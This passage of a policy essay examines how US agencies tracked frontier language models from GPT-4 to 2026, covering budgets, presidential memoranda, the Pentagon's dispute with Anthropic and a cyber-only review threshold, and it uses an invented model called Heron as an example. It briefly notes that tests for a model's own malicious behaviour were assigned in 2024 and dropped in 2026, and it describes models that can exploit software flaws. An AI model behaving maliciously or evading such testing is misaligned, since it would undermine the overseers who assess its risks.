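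GPT-4 is the first of these models that US officials are known to have heard about before its release. Its training ended in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card, and about six months of fine-tuning followed, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023). In January 2023, Altman previewed the model for members of Congress at an off-the-record breakfast, according to *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (The New York Times, 2023). OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, so the legislators heard about it six to ten weeks before its release, but about five months after the main training run had ended.

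They also heard about it from Altman, who was selling it. He told them that OpenAI had built GPT-4 with better security features, a claim they could not check at the breakfast. By then, replicating the leading model was no longer an easy alternative. Altman later said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In four years, officials had gone from being able to build a copy of the leading model to depending on its developer for information.

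### What the 2021 commission expected

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it on AI and defence. The commission finished its work in March 2021, nine months after GPT-3 became available to selected users. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the chapter of the commission's final report that explains the technology, covers systems that write text in one sentence, with a footnote to the GPT-3 paper. The point made there is that few people would have predicted five years earlier that a machine could write prose almost indistinguishable from a human's. The chapter describes the AI of the time as narrow and lists more general AI among the research frontiers of the next decade.

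The introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) shows the commission's main concerns more clearly. It warns of cheap, lethal drones, citing Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions against Armenia in 2020. It also discusses Chinese drone swarms, Russia's plans to automate its forces, disinformation, and hackers with AI tools. The commission foresaw that AI would make cyberattacks worse, but it expected many dangerous applications to need "only modest resources" and to spread widely. An agency that followed this advice would have watched for the global spread of drones and hacking tools rather than for large training runs at a few companies in California.

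The draft also contains the sentence "The AI revolution is not a strategic surprise". The commissioners thought that the country could anticipate how research would turn into applications before facing the full consequences. OpenAI released ChatGPT 22 months after the draft. The commissioners were not unusual, since few researchers in 2021 expected language models to improve as fast as they did.

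### A technology the Pentagon did not pay for

Klein (2025) interviewed Buchanan for *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* about six weeks after the Biden administration ended. According to a summary by the Marketing AI Institute, an education company, Buchanan argued that the Defense Department had funded and helped shape the other revolutionary technologies of the past century from the start, including the microprocessor, the internet and GPS, but had not done so with modern AI.

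Buchanan's point holds for the large training runs behind language models, which companies and their investors paid for. But in the 1950s the US Navy helped pay for the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, and defence money supported AI research at universities for decades afterwards.

A government that pays for a technology routinely learns about it. A defence contract sets milestones, the contractor reports on them, and officials can visit the laboratory. If the Navy had commissioned Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, a programme manager would have known the training schedule before the run began and seen the first test results. Northlight, Heron's developer, raised the money privately, so it owes the Navy no such reports or access.

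Some people have proposed restoring the old arrangement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The government would then know about the most advanced models because it would be helping to build them. The study warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

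### Why agencies ranked language models lower

An agency's legal mission shapes what it looks for. The Air Force has to field aircraft, and the NSA has to collect foreign signals and protect military networks. Until late 2024, no national security agency had a clear published instruction to find out what American companies' general-purpose models could do. Even then, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assigned the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to test companies' models for dangers to the public, and left each agency to judge whether a model it wanted to use suited its own work. An intelligence agency could follow this division of work and never look at a model it did not plan to use.

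But a president can change an agency's mission quickly. In the October 2024 memorandum, the president gave the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and told the Energy Department to seek to develop equivalent tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Agencies' missions therefore better explain why language models were a low priority before that month than why they were afterwards.

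The NSCAI found in its draft that the government lagged behind commercial practice in most areas of AI and was short of technical staff. Two years later, Altman was teaching members of Congress about ChatGPT, his own company's product. At a dinner for 60 House members in May 2023, he had it write a bill naming a post office after one of the hosts, according to The New York Times. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told the newspaper that Altman was a "stakeholder" as well as an expert.

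The shortage of expertise continued in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to start a reserve of outside AI specialists. But the shortage is partly a result of low priority, since agencies recruit for the work they consider important, as the Pentagon did when it found engineers for its drones.

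Officials can also argue that they have little need to track a commercial product in development because the government can buy it when it is ready. The NSCAI's draft recommended that the government leave most AI progress to companies and universities and become "a better customer". This approach is sensible for ordinary tools such as trucks, which the military buys without following the maker's prototypes. It also saves money, since investors pay for the models that fail.

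### Thirteen billion dollars and ten million

Budgets are a rough guide to priorities. The Pentagon's request for the 2026 fiscal year, which officials presented in June 2025, included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. About $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed aircraft. The $13.4 billion is about 1,340 times the $10 million that CAISI receives each year.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in several ways. The larger figure is a request, and Congress may approve more or less. Most of it would buy machines, which cost far more than tests, and CAISI probably could not usefully spend $13 billion. Other agencies also examine language models. The NSA's spending on this is classified, and the Energy Department's laboratories pay for some of the testing from their own budgets.

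CAISI's budget of ten million dollars is very little for the unit that was supposed to be the industry's main point of contact. The Pentagon could have doubled it with less than a tenth of one percent of its autonomy request, but probably did not for institutional reasons. A drone programme has a service that wants the drones, a contractor that builds them and legislators whose districts have the factories. A testing unit in the Commerce Department has few such allies, and when it does its job well, the result is often that no incident occurs.

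Officials became more worried in 2026, but new funding did not immediately follow. The executive order of 2 June, which created the review of covered frontier models, relies on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the new clearinghouse for software flaws, and that it was unclear what resources the agencies would have for tasks such as developing the benchmark.

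### Skills that nobody built in

The case for giving language models a high priority rests on how they acquire their abilities. If the Army orders software to recognise tanks in drone footage, it writes the requirements and so knows in advance what the software is for. Testers only have to find out how well the software does that task, because it won't develop unrelated abilities, such as skill at chemistry.

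A language model has no such list of requirements, and it is trained on text that includes computer code, reports of software flaws and biology papers. A model that is good at finding mistakes in programs can find the ones that let an attacker in, whether or not anyone intended it to. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

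The evidence is best for cyberattacks, because an attempted break-in clearly succeeds or fails, and less direct for weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do this. Two leading companies were thus no longer confident that their models were harmless in biology, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models were dangerous.

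This makes the argument for buying finished products much less convincing. If the Navy wants to use Heron to plan ship repairs and gets it two months late, it loses two months of better planning. If Heron can also break into the Navy's payroll system, the Navy needs to know before Northlight sells the model to everyone on 1 November, or the system could be left undefended.

Officials who read only a company's training plan would miss any skill that the company did not plan, so agencies also need to ask for tests of the model, preferably more than once during its development.

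A sceptic could reply that these skills are less surprising than "unplanned" suggests. Companies work hard to make models better at programming because customers pay for it, and cyber skills rise along with programming skills. An analyst who tested every model on public release and projected the trend in scores could have predicted something like Mythos without access to any unreleased model. This is a good argument against treating early access as the only remedy. It also supports giving language models a higher priority, because the analyst would still need a budget, computers and someone in authority to read the forecast.

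An intelligence agency that ranked drones above language models in 2020 was responding to a weapon that had just helped to decide a war. At the time, GPT-2 could write a passable fake news story and GPT-3 could produce them in quantity. The ranking was harder to defend by late 2024, when government testers saw o1 solve cybersecurity exercises that no earlier model in their comparison had solved.

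### The memorandum of October 2024

President Biden's memorandum of 24 October 2024 shows that part of the government had accepted this argument 17 months before Mythos became public. It describes a "paradigm shift within the AI field" that had happened mostly outside government, and names large language models as the clearest example. It then assigned the work of finding out what such models could do:

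- The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behaviour by the model itself, and the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models.
- The Energy Department was to complete its first nuclear and radiological evaluation of a frontier model no more than 30 days after its nuclear security agency received the model.
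- Any agency that tested AI systems for safety had to share its results with the institute within 30 days, within the limits of classification.
- The institute had to report its findings to the president at least once a year, starting within 270 days.

The last two items addressed the risk that one office may know about a dangerous model while the rest of the government does not, which better access alone does not solve. An annual report would at least have given the president a summary of the testers' findings.

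The target for testing was modest. The institute had already tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out two days before Biden signed the memorandum, and it tested o1 before OpenAI's full release in December. The memorandum called for testing before release but did not specify when in a model's development it should happen, and the companies still had to agree to it.

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. Trump revoked the related executive order on his first day, ending the duty to report training runs, but the memorandum remained formally in force until NSPM-11 replaced it on 5 June 2026. It therefore still applied when the deadline for the first annual report passed in July 2025. Neither administration has published such a report or said whether the president received one.

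NSPM-11, issued in June, has different priorities. It tells agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, and gives them 120 days to revise their buying procedures to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. This implies that in mid-2026 many of these staff were working with older models than an ordinary subscriber had.

The White House also ordered intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. It ordered partnerships with American companies to protect their technology, with help such as threat intelligence, joint attempts to break into systems and staff vetting. Officials could learn a lot about a laboratory's security through these partnerships. But the unclassified text does not require any agency to track which models American companies are training. It does require standard methods for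 testing AI. A classified annex, due by early September, may contain more.

### The contracts of 2025

The Pentagon was buying language models well before NSPM-11. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced contracts worth up to the same amount each for Anthropic, Google and xAI. Together the four could be worth $800 million, or 80 times CAISI's annual budget. The OpenAI contract is for prototypes of frontier AI for both combat and office work, according to the Pentagon's notice. The government committed just under $2 million when it signed that contract, so the $200 million limit reflects what officials were willing to consider more than what they had decided to spend.

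The contracts are evidence that the Pentagon was interested in language models. By the summer of 2025, it wanted them from four competing companies. The July awards are also good evidence that it saw a model as something to buy. A department official presented them as part of a commercial-first approach, in which the military would adapt what companies were already selling.

The published descriptions don't cover access to models in training or notice of the next large training run. Officials can still learn such information by working with a company, the way any large customer hears about a coming product. For example, company engineers who build a prototype for the military may mention what their next model will be able to do.

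In April 2026, OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in Washington to about 50 cyber defence staff from across the federal government, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The company had begun offering the model to vetted users the week before. A source told Axios that agencies had to go through the same vetting as commercial customers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

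In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance or for developing fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected that these terms were vague, and wanted to be able to use AI systems for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic kept its restrictions, the department declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered firms that work with the military to remove Anthropic's software from that work. Anthropic went to court. In April, with the case still under way, it could not take Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government, according to Axios.

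Both sides had serious arguments. A military cannot easily make plans that depend on a tool if the supplier may forbid its use in a particular operation. A company that knows how often its models make mistakes has reason to keep them from choosing targets on their own, even where the law allows it, because a use can be lawful simply because the law has not been updated for the technology.

Neither side's published position addressed what the Pentagon would learn about Anthropic's next model. According to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei at the Pentagon on 24 February and gave him until the end of that week to accept the department's terms. The department was threatening to cut off Anthropic as a supplier over the terms for its existing models. That same day, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model that would alarm officials across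 the government six weeks later.

The accounts of the meeting are incomplete and come from people with an interest in the dispute, so Amodei may have mentioned the new model. If he did, the department still blacklisted the company within days. If he did not, Hegseth met the head of a leading laboratory without learning about the model, which was the most important thing he could have learned there. Either way, the Pentagon's leaders cared a great deal about using Anthropic's models but showed no public interest in following their development.

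This does not hold for everyone in the department. The NSA, which is part of it, was using Mythos Preview by April despite the blacklisting. An administration official told Axios that "all the intel agencies" used Anthropic. The official said that a department such as Energy wants the model because it worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid, and that limits on weapons don't affect it. An agency's interest in a model therefore seems to depend on whether it sees itself as a user or a possible victim.

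NSPM-11 adopted the Pentagon's position on the terms of use. It requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that a mission depends on, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The clause on modifications gives the government a right to information only about systems it already relies on. Northlight would have to tell the Navy before changing the version of Heron that plans ship repairs, but not before training Heron's successor.

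The memorandum allows agencies to grant exceptions of up to a year for companies that would otherwise lose their contracts. Testing is one permitted reason, evidently because the government may need to examine the models of a company it refuses to buy from. Sharing threat intelligence is another.

### The shift after Mythos

Mythos reordered agencies' priorities faster than any memorandum had. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that the administration spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's safety measures, and that Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that building, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the future. Fifteen months after taking office, the administration was preparing to vet new models before release. The law firm A&O Shearman also attributes the policy change to Mythos and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

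In late April, three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on their new models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) described this as one of the first such briefings on cyber threats for lawmakers.

Officials agreed that the models mattered but disagreed on what to do about them. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that future models might go through a process like new drug approval, and colleagues quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. An industry source described a dispute over whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should do the testing. Another source said that days after CAISI announced its new agreements in May, someone told its staff to take the web page down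 and gave no reason.

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, argued against concentrating on American companies because he expected Chinese and other models to have advanced cyber skills within about six months. He wanted the government to use that time to strengthen its systems. But his forecast also gives officials a strong reason to study American models early, because if rivals are six months behind, an unreleased American model is the best available preview of what an attacker will soon have.

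By late June the administration had gone further than vetting. It asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Senior officials' attention had shifted within weeks, but budgets and staffing take at least a year to change and had not yet done so.

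### A threshold for cyber skills only

The June order makes a model "covered" if it passes a classified threshold of cyber capability, and it sets no threshold for anything else. The difference from the 2024 memorandum is large:

| What the government should find out about a model | Memorandum of October 2024 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute; classified tests by the NSA | Classified benchmark; decision by the NSA's director |
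| Help with biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute; plans for classified tests | Not mentioned |
| Help with nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Not mentioned |
| Malicious behaviour by the model itself | AI Safety Institute | Not mentioned |
| Automating the development of other dangerous models | AI Safety Institute | Not mentioned |

The order's text on the White House website does not explain the choice, but several explanations are plausible. One is that the model that prompted the order caused alarm because of its cyber skills. The House Republican Policy Committee summary likewise describes the danger as models that can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. Another is that the agencies in charge, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, protect banks and networks and don't have much expertise in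 biological viruses.

Cyber skills are also easier to measure, because a program can check automatically whether a simulated break-in has worked. Testers need biologists to grade a model's answers, and perhaps volunteers in a laboratory, to find out whether it would help someone grow a dangerous virus, so a biology threshold would have been much harder to finish in 60 days. An administration that opposed regulation also had reason to keep the review narrow by using one criterion instead of five.

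The omission matters less if dangerous skills improve together. A model that gets better at reasoning usually gets better at both programming and biology, so a cyber threshold would catch most leading general-purpose models, whatever their other abilities. CAISI also still tests models for biological and chemical risks under its agreements, and evaluating frontier models for such risks is one of its tasks under America's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

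But hacking skill and knowledge of biology need not rise together in every model. In the earlier examples, the July version of Heron broke into 50 of 100 simulated networks, short of the threshold of 60, and Heron with its safeguards removed could correctly answer 80 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. If the July version knew as much about viruses, it still would not be covered, and the order would give Northlight no way to show it to the NSA as a covered model. A model trained mainly on biological data could fall much further below the threshold and be more dangerous. CAISI might still test either model, but only if the company had an agreement with CAISI and offered the model for testing.

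A cyber threshold could even miss a model that threatens computer networks. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in encryption in the autumn of 2026 did so through mathematics. If the benchmark consists mostly of simulated break-ins, a model that was very good at cryptography but mediocre at breaking into networks could score below the threshold. The NSA employs many mathematicians and may well have thought of this, but the benchmark's contents are secret.

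The threshold could also change. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), secrecy may give the government some discretion to widen or narrow the review without public notice or consultation. The framework's reported definition refers to "national security risks" in general, which could be a sign that officials have already widened the review. The Congressional Research Service warns of the opposite danger, that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage. The NSA's director could add cryptography to the benchmark as a cyber skill. Adding biology would be harder to justify, because the order lets the director decide only about "advanced cyber capabilities."
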